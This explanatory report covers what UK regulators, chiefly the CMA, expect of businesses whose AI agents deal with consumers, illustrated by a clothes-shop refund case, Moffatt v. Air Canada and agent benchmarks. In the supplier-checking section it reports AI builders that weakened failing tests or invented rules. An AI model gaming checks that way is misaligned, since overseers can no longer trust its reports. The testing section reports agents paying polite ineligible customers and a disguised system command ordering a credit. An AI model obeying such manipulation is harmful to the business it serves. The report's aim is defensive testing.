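# What regulators expect of businesses that deploy AI agents to deal with consumers

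## Who answers for what a business's AI agent does?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), one of the public bodies that enforce consumer law in the UK, says a business that uses an AI agent has to put things right when the agent misleads a customer or wrongly keeps their money, even if another company built the agent. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out, rather than only producing text. Businesses use agents to answer customers' queries, process refunds, recommend products and manage marketing campaigns, and consumer law covers all of this work. In its March 2026 research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*, the CMA advises businesses to focus on "robust training of systems, monitoring, and refinement, supported by appropriate human oversight".

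### From a message to an action

Suppose a customer asks an online clothes shop to refund a coat that arrived five weeks ago and does not fit. UK law lets people cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. This shop's own terms allow 60 days, so the customer is in time.

With fixed automation, the customer fills in a returns form and a program applies a rule that a programmer wrote beforehand, such as allowing refunds only within 60 days. The program handles only the cases the programmer foresaw and cannot interpret a free-text message. A chatbot can interpret the message and generate a reply in ordinary language that explains the 60-day policy and perhaps links to the form, but the customer still has to make the claim.

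An agent goes further. It looks up the order in the shop's records and the returns terms, compares the delivery date with the time limit and concludes that the customer qualifies. It may ask whether the coat is unworn. Then it emails a returns label, instructs the payment system to refund the card once the parcel arrives, and closes the case. The model chose each step based on the results of the previous one, without a sequence set by a programmer, so a different message would have led to different steps.

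The CMA makes the same distinctions. Agents "sense (perceive their environment), decide and act", whereas traditional automation follows predefined rules and today's chatbots mainly generate responses. It adds that a combination of features makes a system an agent, rather than any single technical one. These features are some independence from continuous human supervision, a goal to pursue, reasoning over several steps and, potentially, the ability to act across different systems. The boundary between chatbot and agent is therefore gradual. A chatbot that gains permission to refund small sums has become an agent for that purpose, even if its chat window looks the same.

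If a chatbot misstates the returns period, the customer is misinformed but may still apply for a refund. An agent working from the same mistake refuses the refund, closes the case, and does the same to every similar customer until somebody notices. Businesses seem aware of this risk. In March 2026 the CMA found that most of them used agents in "bounded and controlled ways", with limited authority in dealings with consumers and frequent escalation of cases to staff.

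### Provider, deployer, consumer, regulator

The coat refund involves several parties. The provider supplies the model or the finished agent. Often there are two providers, one that trains the underlying model and another that builds a customer-service product on it. The deployer is the business that uses the agent with its customers, here the clothes shop. The consumer is the person who bought the coat, and some consumers are beginning to use a personal AI agent to shop or complain for them. The regulator depends on the subject: the CMA for consumer law, the Information Commission (ICO) for data protection, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for financial services and Ofcom for communications. These four coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

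In a DRCF foresight paper, as summarised in Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, model providers have a role in monitoring and emergency controls, the companies that build systems on the models adapt those tools to the setting, and deployers oversee the agent while it runs. The forum acknowledges that having so many contributors makes it far harder to attribute liability for a harm than with conventional software, but it says no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence from a deployer.

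### How many businesses use them

Surveys from 2026 measure the use of consumer-facing agents only roughly. The closest is McKinsey's annual survey, which 1,719 people answered in May and June, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents at organisations with revenues of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Most of these agents never deal with customers, because companies use them mainly in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports from the same survey that the figure is 9% for service operations and 8% for marketing and sales. These shares exclude firms still running pilots, but they are well above those for ordinary high-street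 businesses, because more than a third of the respondents who gave a company size worked for billion-dollar organisations.

Official statistics cover ordinary high-street businesses but mostly count all AI together rather than agents separately. The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology, up from about 12% in late 2023. Only 18% used large language models, which most current agents run on. Wholesale and retail firms were well behind in adopting AI, at 15.7%, according to IADS's *Wholesale and retail businesses slower to adopt AI than other sectors*. Retail also lags in the US, where Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts adoption at 19.8% for all firms in May 2026 and around 14% for retail. Since agents are a form of AI, these figures set a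 rough upper limit on the share of firms using them. The only official UK figure for agents is old. In telephone interviews between February and May 2025 for *AI Adoption Research*, a survey by the UK's science and technology department, DSIT, 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agents, or about one business in ninety.

Vendors in this market publish higher numbers. Talkdesk, which sells customer-service automation, reported in August 2026 that 98% of organisations used AI somewhere in their dealings with customers. But only 15% combined agents with coordination across departments to resolve a customer's need from start to finish, according to the Agile Brand Guide's *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience faster than they can* (2026). The 15% figure is more informative, because a vendor has little reason to understate it. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm,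 surveyed 199 heads of customer service in April and May and found that their spending on AI had risen by 38% while their overall budgets grew by 2%.

Only a minority of businesses so far use AI agents to deal with consumers, and large companies are much more likely to do so than smaller ones. Because large companies also have the most customers, the share of consumers who have dealt with an agent is probably much higher than the share of businesses that run one.

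### The employee rule

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA's guidance for businesses, states that a business is responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or provides the agent. If a shop assistant wrongly turns away a customer, the shop is responsible even if a temping agency trained the assistant badly. The same applies if the shop's AI agent makes that mistake because a software company built it badly.

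The duty to treat customers fairly rests directly on the business, which can breach it through a person, a web page or a piece of software. The rule therefore does not depend on giving software any legal status. In law, an "agent" is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and can commit the principal to a contract. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, points out that whether AI agents are agents in this sense remains unsettled, because they have no legal personality. The answer makes little difference for the CMA's purposes.

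All this is hardest for a firm that cannot inspect the model it relies on, as is usually the case. The ONS found that free software and bought-in software were the most common routes to AI, and that free software came first in wholesale and retail. Such a firm can see what goes into the agent and what comes out, but it cannot examine the model's training data or find out why the model chose one step over another. It may not even know when the provider swaps in a new version. The CMA still expects the firm to check that the provider has prepared the agent to comply with consumer law, and warns that a firm that fails to check may itself break the law.

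A deployer can supervise an AI agent without seeing its inner workings, just as an employer supervises an employee without seeing into their head. It can give the agent instructions, try it out on easy cases, read some of its work and take tasks away if the work is poor. But a confused employee misleads one customer at a time, while an agent can give the same wrong answer in thousands of conversations at once. A supplier's update can also change an agent's behaviour overnight.

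In a November 2026 statement about Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, the CMA said that suppliers of such products "will always have far more information than their customers do" about limitations and risks. The CMA was referring to consumers, but a small shop that subscribes to a customer-service agent is not much better placed, and it lacks the protection that consumer law gives a private buyer.

Contracts can soften the rule's effect. The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) advises deployers to check whether their supplier agreements support compliance, and Bristows recommend talking to suppliers about the updates an agent needs. A deployer might also negotiate an indemnity, a promise by the provider to cover the deployer's losses. Such terms settle who bears the cost in the end, but SCL's *When AI Acts* stresses that they do not remove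 the deployer's liability to the regulator. Customers can also still pursue the deployer.

The case for holding the shop responsible is that the customer dealt only with the shop and cannot find out which of three companies caused the error. The shop also decided what the agent may do, and it profits from the savings. But some faults lie in the model, where no deployer can fix them, and a small retailer has almost no bargaining power over a large provider. These objections matter in deciding who should finally pay. They are a weaker reason to send the customer elsewhere, because a deployer that cannot verify its agent can always give it less to do, for instance by letting it approve refunds but never refuse them.

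### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

On this point, lawyers most readily cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case about a chatbot decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to the ruling, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices that the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could also claim the lower rate, and asked them to do so "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

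The reply was wrong. Its words "bereavement fares" linked to a page on the same website whose policy said the airline did not consider requests after travel. Moffatt booked the outward flight for C$794.98 and, a few days later, the return for C$845.38. An airline employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee had discussed claiming it after travel.

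Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and then exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada said it had also provided a C$200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt denied accepting it. Moffatt took the claim for C$880 to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims in British Columbia.

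Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". It also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website, and it relied on terms in its tariff (its standard conditions).

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the dispute as one of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the other side owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed the passenger a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. He understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He concluded that the chatbot was "still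 just a part of Air Canada's website" and that it made no difference whether information came from a static page or a chatbot.

The argument about the correct page fared no better. Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The argument from the tariff failed for want of proof, because the airline never produced the relevant terms. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, C$812.02 in all. (The ruling contains two ten-dollar slips of arithmetic, both in the airline's favour; on its own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.)

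Lawyers disagree about how significant the ruling is. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian lawyer's commentary, presents it as a milestone but also as an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools. In Daly and others' *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), an email exchange between legal scholars, Steve Hedley called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar disputes to follow. Hedley's view is stronger on the question of precedent, because the tribunal is the equivalent of Ontario's Small Claims Court, as Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* notes, and no court in Canada or the UK has to follow it.

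The facts limit the ruling further. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the ruling does not establish that the software used modern AI, and the chatbot did nothing beyond answering questions. Air Canada also did not file its terms, and a company that did might have a stronger contractual defence. Liability rested on negligence: Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and did not need to decide how much care would have been enough. The reasoning about the website still carries over to other cases, and it applies to an agent at least as well as to a chatbot, because a company that communicates with customers through software is still the one communicating.

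### What the CMA published, and what force it has

The CMA set out more fully what care involves for UK businesses in two documents issued on 9 March 2026. *Agentic AI and consumers* surveys the technology, its benefits and its risks. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* gives short, practical guidance in four steps. First, a business should tell customers that they are dealing with an agent if knowing this might affect their decisions. Second, it should train the agent to respect consumer law. Training here covers the agent's data, instructions and tests, and need not involve changing the model. Third, it should monitor the agent's results, behaviour and compliance once it is live. Fourth, it should refine the agent quickly when a fault appears, for example by rewriting its prompts. The guidance includes human oversight under monitoring, whereas *Agentic AI and consumers* lists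 it separately.

The March text still appears to be the current one. On 30 October 2026 the CMA and its three partner regulators published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a separate joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The CMA added a note about it to the web page of *Agentic AI and consumers*, but the statement does not revise the guidance. When the CMA commented on Muse on 24 November, it referred to its guidance from "earlier this year" and mentioned no new version.

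The CMA's guidance sets out how it interprets consumer law, but is not legally binding. The binding rules are in legislation, most of which doesn't mention AI. This legislation includes the Consumer Rights Act 2015 on faulty goods, the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 on cancellation, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 on misleading and unfair practices. A court can enforce these rules against a business even if the business doesn't know about the CMA's four steps. RPC describe the guidance as a useful starting point for understanding what the CMA will expect when it uses its enforcement powers.

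Ignoring the CMA's guidance is not in itself illegal, so a shop whose agent treats every customer correctly has broken no law. The CMA does not tie some of its instructions to any statute. For example, it tells businesses to make sure "there is a human in the loop" but cites no provision that requires one. A firm that caught its agent's errors by other means could argue that it had met its legal duties.

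If an agent misleads someone, the CMA can fine the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A firm that neither tested its agent nor checked its work will struggle to show that it took the matter seriously. Businesses that follow the guidance are not immune either, because the CMA holds a business responsible if its agent does something illegal and makes no exception for careful training and monitoring. The CMA does not quantify "regularly", "quickly" or "appropriate steps", so each firm has to judge how much preparation and checking a particular agent needs.

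## What must a firm do before its agent deals with customers?

Most firms prepare an AI agent by adapting a finished model to a job, using documents, written instructions and connections to their own systems. The CMA counts all of this, along with testing before launch, as training. In its guidance, it tells businesses to consider first what the agent will do and how that might affect customers, and then what data and instructions the agent needs.

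Suppose the online clothes shop from the coat example is a large retailer whose agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day. A mistake in preparing the agent that causes errors in one request in a hundred would affect 20 customers a day.

### Data, instructions and consent

To decide a refund, the agent needs the delivery date, the price, the delivery charge, the payment method and the terms that applied when the customer bought. Outdated terms can do harm if the agent still has access to them. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents that AI systems had built from the records of fictional companies. Even when agents held every relevant rule, the share of an airline's requests they resolved fell from about seven in ten to about one in three once six or more outdated versions of the rules had accumulated. A retailer that connects its agent to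 a shared folder with five years of returns policies risks the same problem.

The agent's instructions must cover customers' rights under both statute and the shop's own terms. They must also keep the agent from misleading people, and the CMA considers what an agent leaves out as well as what it says. If the shop owes a customer £80 and the agent offers an £80 voucher without mentioning that the money could go back to their card, the offer is accurate but the customer cannot make an informed choice.

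The agent also needs the customer's clear consent before it refunds a cancelled order with a voucher, because the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 require a shop to use the original payment method unless the customer expressly agrees to something else. Paid extras need clear consent too. The CMA has fined the retailer Marks Electrical for automatically opting customers in to additional charges, according to *Agentic AI*, a briefing by the law firm TLT. An agent that added delivery insurance unless the customer objected would be doing much the same thing.

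### Refund law as test cases

The CMA calls testing "a crucial part" of training and mentions two methods. Unit testing checks one small piece of a system by itself, such as the calculation of days since delivery. A/B testing gives comparable requests to two versions of the agent and compares the results. A retailer can run A/B tests before launch with past requests or simulated customers, so that no real customer suffers from the worse version. TLT also recommends scenario tests and a review of edge cases, which are unusual requests near the limit of a rule.

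Refund law provides many edge cases for testing an agent. Under the 2013 Regulations, a buyer who cancels within 14 days gets back the price and the standard delivery charge. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets a buyer reject faulty goods for a full refund within 30 days. After that, the retailer can usually insist on a repair or replacement first. If the retailer's own 60-day terms cover only unworn clothes and refund only the price, it can write tests on either side of each of these limits, counting days from delivery.

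| The customer's situation | Correct decision | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Changes their mind on day 10, after wearing the coat to a party | Refund, with at most a deduction for lost value | 2013 Regulations |
| Changes their mind on day 14, coat unworn | Refund the price and standard delivery | 2013 Regulations |
| Changes their mind on day 15, coat unworn | Refund the price only | Shop's terms |
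| Changes their mind on day 61, coat unworn | Refuse and explain why | No right applies |
| Badly sewn lining has torn, day 30 | Refund in full | 2015 Act |
| Badly sewn lining has torn, day 31 | Offer repair or replacement | 2015 Act |
| Badly sewn lining has torn, day 90 | Offer repair or replacement | 2015 Act |

An agent given only the shop's terms would get the first and last rows wrong. It would turn away the party-goer because the coat has been worn, and the customer with the torn lining because 60 days have passed. The CMA warns of such errors in its refund example, where it tells firms to check that decisions reflect the nature of the request and any differences in time limits or amounts due.

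Real customers rarely set out the facts as neatly as a table does. Devanathan and colleagues wrote many of their test cases in pairs, in which two customers open with the same message but have different circumstances that they reveal only when asked. An agent that guesses instead of asking gets at least one of the two wrong. In one pair, both customers want to "send this coat back", one because they no longer like it and the other because the lining is torn.

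Other customers gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message. Agents resolved 66% of requests from plain, cooperative customers but less than half that share from those who corrected themselves, often because the agent had already paid out or changed a record. When customers without a valid claim politely asked the agent to skip the usual steps, roughly nine in ten agents paid them, even when the agent had been given the rule against it. Yet no agent obeyed a message disguised as a system command that ordered a $500 credit. A retailer that tests only for crude attacks would therefore miss the more ordinary problem of agents giving in to polite requests.

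Gaps in the written policy caused just as much trouble. The researchers deleted the clause that named the team responsible for one type of request. The right response was then to leave the field blank or hand the case to a person. Agents from six of the seven AI builders failed every one of these cases. They picked a team that appeared only in a retired note and told the customer that the request had gone there. The retailer might run a similar test with a customer who received the coat as a gift, if its policy does not mention gifts.

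The researchers ran all these agents on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and tested each configuration only once, so another model might do better or worse. The test situations are still worth copying, whichever model a firm uses.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose the retailer picks 300 past requests at random, its staff work out the right answers, and the agent gets all 300 right. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For 300 tests, the upper bound is therefore about 1%.

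With 300 tests and no failures, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. The retailer handles 60,000 requests in 30 days, so its test results are compatible with as many as 600 wrong decisions in that time. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 300 tests are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to 60 wrong decisions takes 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure in the original 300 would raise the bound from about 1% to just under 1.6%, or about 940 wrong decisions.

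Running 3,000 tests need not cost much. One of the cheaper designs that Devanathan and colleagues measured cost about $0.16 per request, so 3,000 requests would cost about $480, plus the cost of simulating the customers. The staff time needed to establish the right answer to each request costs more.

The formula assumes the tests are independent and resemble the requests the agent will receive. If the retailer writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, the resulting 300 tests may provide little more evidence than 30 would. Thirty tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate. Hand-picked edge cases are useful for finding faults, but they are a poor guide to how often the agent will fail in ordinary use.

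Rare requests need their own set of tests. Suppose 2% of requests concern faults that appear after day 30. A random sample of 300 would contain about six of them, and if the agent handled all six correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for such requests would still be 39%. The retailer receives 1,200 such requests in 30 days, so the agent could mishandle some 470 of them despite passing every test. Sampling live conversations adds evidence after launch, but by then the errors affect real customers.

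Passing each test once is also weak evidence, because the same agent can handle the same request differently another time. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent tries will succeed eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43). Another agent could also average 90% but fail on the same tenth of cases every time and handle the rest correctly on all eight tries. That agent repeatedly wrongs the same type of customer, but repeated testing will find the fault, and the retailer can then stop giving it those cases, which is harder to do when failures are random.

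### How reliable agents are at customer service

The most widely used tests of customer-service agents come from Sierra, a company that sells such agents. *τ-bench* ("tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent working for a fictional shop or airline. A second language model plays the customer and follows private instructions, while the agent consults a written policy and uses software tools to look up and change records. At the end, a program checks that the database matches the one correct result and that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. In one of the 115 retail tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The shop's rules allow either the return or the exchange, but not both, and she wants whichever saves her more money.

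The paper also introduced pass^k, a measure of consistency. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k tries at a task, averaged over tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of retail tasks on one try and about 25% on all eight tries. If its failures had been random and equally likely on every task, the second figure would have been only 2%. The model was therefore reliable on some tasks and failed often or always on others.

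Scores have risen a lot since then. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) reran 11 models on the English tasks and corrected a scoring error. In retail, the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, completed 88.9% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 81.3%. They tested Claude Fable 5 only on their Japanese version, where it completed 84.5% of tasks in retail and 99.4% in telecoms support.

Flaws in the test caused some of the remaining failures. Yano and colleagues found that about a tenth of the retail and airline tasks were invalid, for example because the customer had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use. Qwen3.5-397B still failed 10% of the time on the valid English retail tasks. The researchers also had a model identify the cause of each failure in the Japanese version. It attributed failures to the agent in about 7% of retail conversations for one leading model and 8.5%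 for another, and attributed the other failures to the simulated customer or the test. Good agents therefore get somewhat more than nine in ten of these tasks right when the returns policy is short and explicit. The tasks are probably harder than an ordinary refund request, so the retailer could hope for better.

AI agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their average success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They also reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail. Over those 24 months, reliability rose only a little overall, with moderate gains in customer service. The agents handled tool failures well, but many still had trouble when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Two customers with the same claim could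 therefore get different answers because one wrote "cancel" and the other "end".

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules across all the models, although the newest models broke the rules much less often. The customer-service part of the study covers only 26 airline tasks, because Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 that had errors. A language model judged the breaches. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a larger gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly. An agent running on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten tries, but only about 36% all ten times. Those tasks involved operating a computer rather than serving customers.

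Agents do much worse when they have to find the rules for themselves. In March 2026 Sierra added a fictional bank whose policies fill 698 documents. The average task draws on 18.6 of them and takes 9.5 actions, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on one try and 9.3% on all four tries. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists a top score of 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max, in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. When Sierra gave agents the exact documents they needed, the best model at launch still completed only about 40% of tasks.

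Spoken conversations are even harder for agents. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reported in March 2026 that text agents that reason before replying completed about 85% of tasks. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% in clear audio and 26% to 38% with realistic noise and interruptions. They often failed because they misheard a name or email address and then could not verify the customer. A retailer that tests its agent only by chat will therefore not know how well it handles phone calls.

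### From benchmark policies to a firm's own

A refund agent's work falls somewhere between the benchmark's retail and banking tasks. Its policy may be only a few pages long, as in the retail tasks, but it is private and the model did not see it in training. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of how agents learn from feedback, argues that the banking tasks are closer to most real deployments because organisations rely on internal knowledge that no model was trained on. That fairly describes a bank or an insurer, but it is less true of a clothes shop that can fit its whole returns policy into the agent's instructions.

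Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench*, offer a way to check whether success on public policies carries over to private ones. They changed every value in the retail and airline policies so that a model could not rely on remembered answers, and asked AI systems to build agents from a business's records. In retail, agents built by an expert who knew the correct rules succeeded 84.0% of the time, in line with scores on the public tasks, while the best AI builder's agents succeeded 72.8% of the time. Across all the tasks, most of which concerned banking, the expert's agents succeeded 82.2% of the time and the best AI builder's agents 23.9%.

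The expert's results suggest that an agent can follow unfamiliar rules about as well as public ones if someone gives it the right rules. Most of the AI builders' shortfall came from failing to find those rules. They searched the records by keyword without reading them properly and rarely asked the client anything. In tasks where the client held some of the requirements, agents scored 0.16 on average when their builder asked no questions and 0.50 when it asked four or more.

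Devanathan and colleagues attribute more of the failures to the finished agent. In their tests, most failures happened even though the agent had the relevant rule, and about four in ten of the airline's requests failed when no rule was missing. The studies probably differ because of the size of the task. The bank in Shi and colleagues' study had 2,969 facts to recover, while the companies in Devanathan and colleagues' study had between 17 and 51 rules. A clothes shop's refund policy is closer in size to those companies' rules. Its staff should be able to give the agent the rules without much difficulty, but they still need to test whether it asks the right questions and applies the rules to the answers.

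Benchmarks can help a retailer rule out weak models, but the retailer still needs to run its own tests, because benchmarks don't measure whether its agent will correctly tell a customer that a torn lining on day 90 still entitles them to a repair.

### Checking a supplier's agent

A retailer that buys a ready-made agent still has to check how the agent was prepared, whatever the contract says about who bears the losses. TLT advises firms to find out how a supplier trains and governs its systems.

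A headline success rate is a poor guide for a firm because it can leave out failures. Yano and colleagues found that the original *τ-bench* software excluded a conversation from the average when the model repeatedly returned an empty or malformed reply, even though a customer who receives a blank message has had no help. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 85.3% in retail on this basis, but 50.9% once the researchers counted those conversations as failures.

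An agent can also pass some tests by doing nothing. Many airline tasks in the original *τ-bench* require the agent to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that ends every conversation immediately would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. The retailer's own test for day 61 should therefore check both that no money moved and that the agent told the customer why it refused.

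A retailer should ask the supplier which tasks it tested the agent on, how many times it ran each one and how it counted conversations that broke down. The retailer also needs to know which model the agent runs on and whether the supplier will give notice before that model changes, since a result for one version is weak evidence about the next. The best check is for the retailer to test the agent on its own cases before signing.

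A firm has good reason to keep those test cases from the agent's builder. In six builds that Shi and colleagues examined, an AI builder whose agent failed the builder's own tests weakened the tests and left the agent unchanged. Another builder could not find a rule, so it invented one and adjusted the agent until it followed that rule. All of these builders had written their own tests. Separate tests only help if their author knows the right answers, and the law firm Taylor Wessing recommends that someone who knows consumer law carry out both the training and the testing.

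### What the agent may see and do

Even after 3,000 clean tests, an agent could still make 60 wrong decisions a month, so a retailer also needs to limit the damage a wrong decision can do. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The risks listed in CISA's notice of the guidance include privilege escalation, in which a system gains more access than it should have. McMurrough, Skeath and Ramirez (2026) explain in *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* that the guidance covers systems of one or more agents, so it applies to a single refund agent.

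The agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for it by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by the agent developer TinyFish. This is security advice, and consumer law does not require firms to follow it. But the advice suits the retailer's problem, because a mistake and an attack can both lead to thousands of wrong refunds.

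The first step in containment is to limit what the agent can access. The refund agent needs to read only the orders of the customer it is talking to. It needs to be able to start a refund to the card used for the order, but not to change a delivery date or send money to a new account. The payment system can block any refund larger than the order and stop all refunds if the daily total passes a set limit. If refunds come to £90,000 on a normal day, a limit of £130,000 would catch a fault that paid every refund twice, but would miss one that overpaid a few customers each day.

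Limits of this sort belong in the software around the model, because the model may disregard a written instruction not to pay ineligible customers, as happened with polite callers in Devanathan and colleagues' tests. Most of the agents in that study could use the refund and credit tools directly and decided for themselves who qualified. Most of the few that refused ineligible customers were designed to work through a checklist of conditions before paying. The retailer can also have a program confirm that the order exists, count the days since delivery and check that the order hasn't already been refunded. The model then has to judge only what a program cannot, such as whether the customer is describing a fault.

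A firm can keep its agent's actions reversible mainly by delaying the steps that are hard to undo. If the agent sends a returns label at once but releases the money only when the parcel arrives, the firm has several days to catch a mistake. Asking customers to confirm the item and the amount before the agent acts would also help those who correct themselves in their next message. The CMA lists mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions among the safeguards in its example of a personal shopping agent, and this safeguard suits a shop's agent equally well.

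Spending limits mainly protect the retailer. They don't help a customer whose valid claim the agent rejects, and consumer law is mainly concerned with that customer. The retailer can also limit refusals, for example by letting the agent pay claims up to a set amount and requiring it to pass any claim it would reject to staff. If the agent would refuse 10% of 2,000 daily requests, staff would have to handle 200 cases a day, and the retailer would lose part of the saving it wanted from using an agent.

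### When to tell customers that they are dealing with AI

UK consumer law has no general rule that a business must label an AI agent, but Taylor Wessing notes that saying nothing could amount to a misleading practice or omission. The CMA's test is whether people might decide differently if they knew they were dealing with AI. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure directly.

Whether a refund agent is human or software will usually matter to the customer. A customer who believes that an experienced member of staff has turned down their claim may give up, whereas one who knows that software did so may ask for a person or check their rights. Giving the agent a human first name and a staff photograph makes customers more likely to think it is human. A sentence at the start of the chat saying that the agent is software is easy to add, so the retailer has little to gain from arguing that its customers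 would not care. The retailer should also test what the agent replies when someone asks whether it is human.

The CMA also warns against overstating what AI does. A shop could mislead customers by advertising an "AI adviser" that follows a fixed script. If a service uses an agent to find the cheapest deals, the CMA says the business should clearly disclose how much of the market the agent has looked at, what data it searched and any links with suppliers. Even customers who know the adviser is an AI can make a bad choice if they wrongly think it has compared every deal.

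Labelling the agent as AI does not excuse a wrong answer. If the agent tells a customer with a torn lining that the returns period has ended, the statement misleads them even if the chat window says "AI assistant" at the top. A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes is unlikely to help the shop much either, because the customer still can't tell which answers are wrong.

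## What must a firm monitor once the agent is live?

The CMA asks businesses to check regularly that a live agent is delivering the right results, behaving as intended and complying with consumer law. An agent can pass some of these checks and fail others. If the retailer's agent has been given only the 60-day returns policy and turns away the customer whose badly sewn lining tore on day 90, it is behaving as intended, but the retailer is breaking the law. Another customer might get the correct refund only because the agent guessed that the coat was faulty instead of asking. An agent that pays someone with no valid claim has produced the wrong result, but this costs the shop money and doesn't deny anyone their rights.

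### Turning the checks into measures

In its March research paper, the CMA lists errors, bias, complaints and unintended outcomes as things to monitor, but a retailer still has to work out how to count them.

| What to measure | How the retailer could measure it | Which check it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | Share of reviewed cases in which staff, working from the order record and the law, reach a different answer | Right results |
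| Unauthorised actions | Refunds to a different card, altered records, messages to outside addresses | Intended behaviour |
| Failed escalations | Customers who asked for a person but never reached a staff queue | Intended behaviour |
| Misleading statements | Share of reviewed replies that misstate a right, price or deadline, or omit one that matters | Legal compliance |
| Missing consent | Vouchers and paid extras with no record that the customer agreed | Legal compliance |
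| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 decisions for each type of request, and the share that prove justified | All three |
| Unequal outcomes | Wrong-decision rates for different groups of customers | Right results and legal compliance |

The retailer has to count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately, because they can cancel out in the total amount refunded. To check escalations, it has to compare the agent's conversations with the staff queue, because the conversation alone may not reveal a failure, as when the agents that Devanathan and colleagues tested referred customers to a team named only in a retired note.

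Bias is harder to measure. Different groups may make different kinds of request, so the retailer needs to compare how often the agent wrongly refuses each group's requests, not just how often it refuses them. If the agent gets 0.5% of requests from fluent English writers wrong and 1% of requests from everyone else, the retailer would have to review about 4,700 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Replaying old requests in a test copy of the agent takes less work. Staff change only the customer's name or the fluency of the writing and count how often the decision changes.

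The CMA tells firms to act especially quickly on faults that affect vulnerable customers, but does not explain how to recognise those customers. A clothes shop rarely knows that someone is ill, recently bereaved or short of money unless they mention it. The shop can search chats for such remarks and review more of the chats that contain them. It can also look for signs that a customer is struggling, such as asking the same question three times or leaving the chat halfway through. A person who abandons a valid claim never receives a decision, so a review of decisions alone would miss them.

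### Why speed and satisfaction scores mislead

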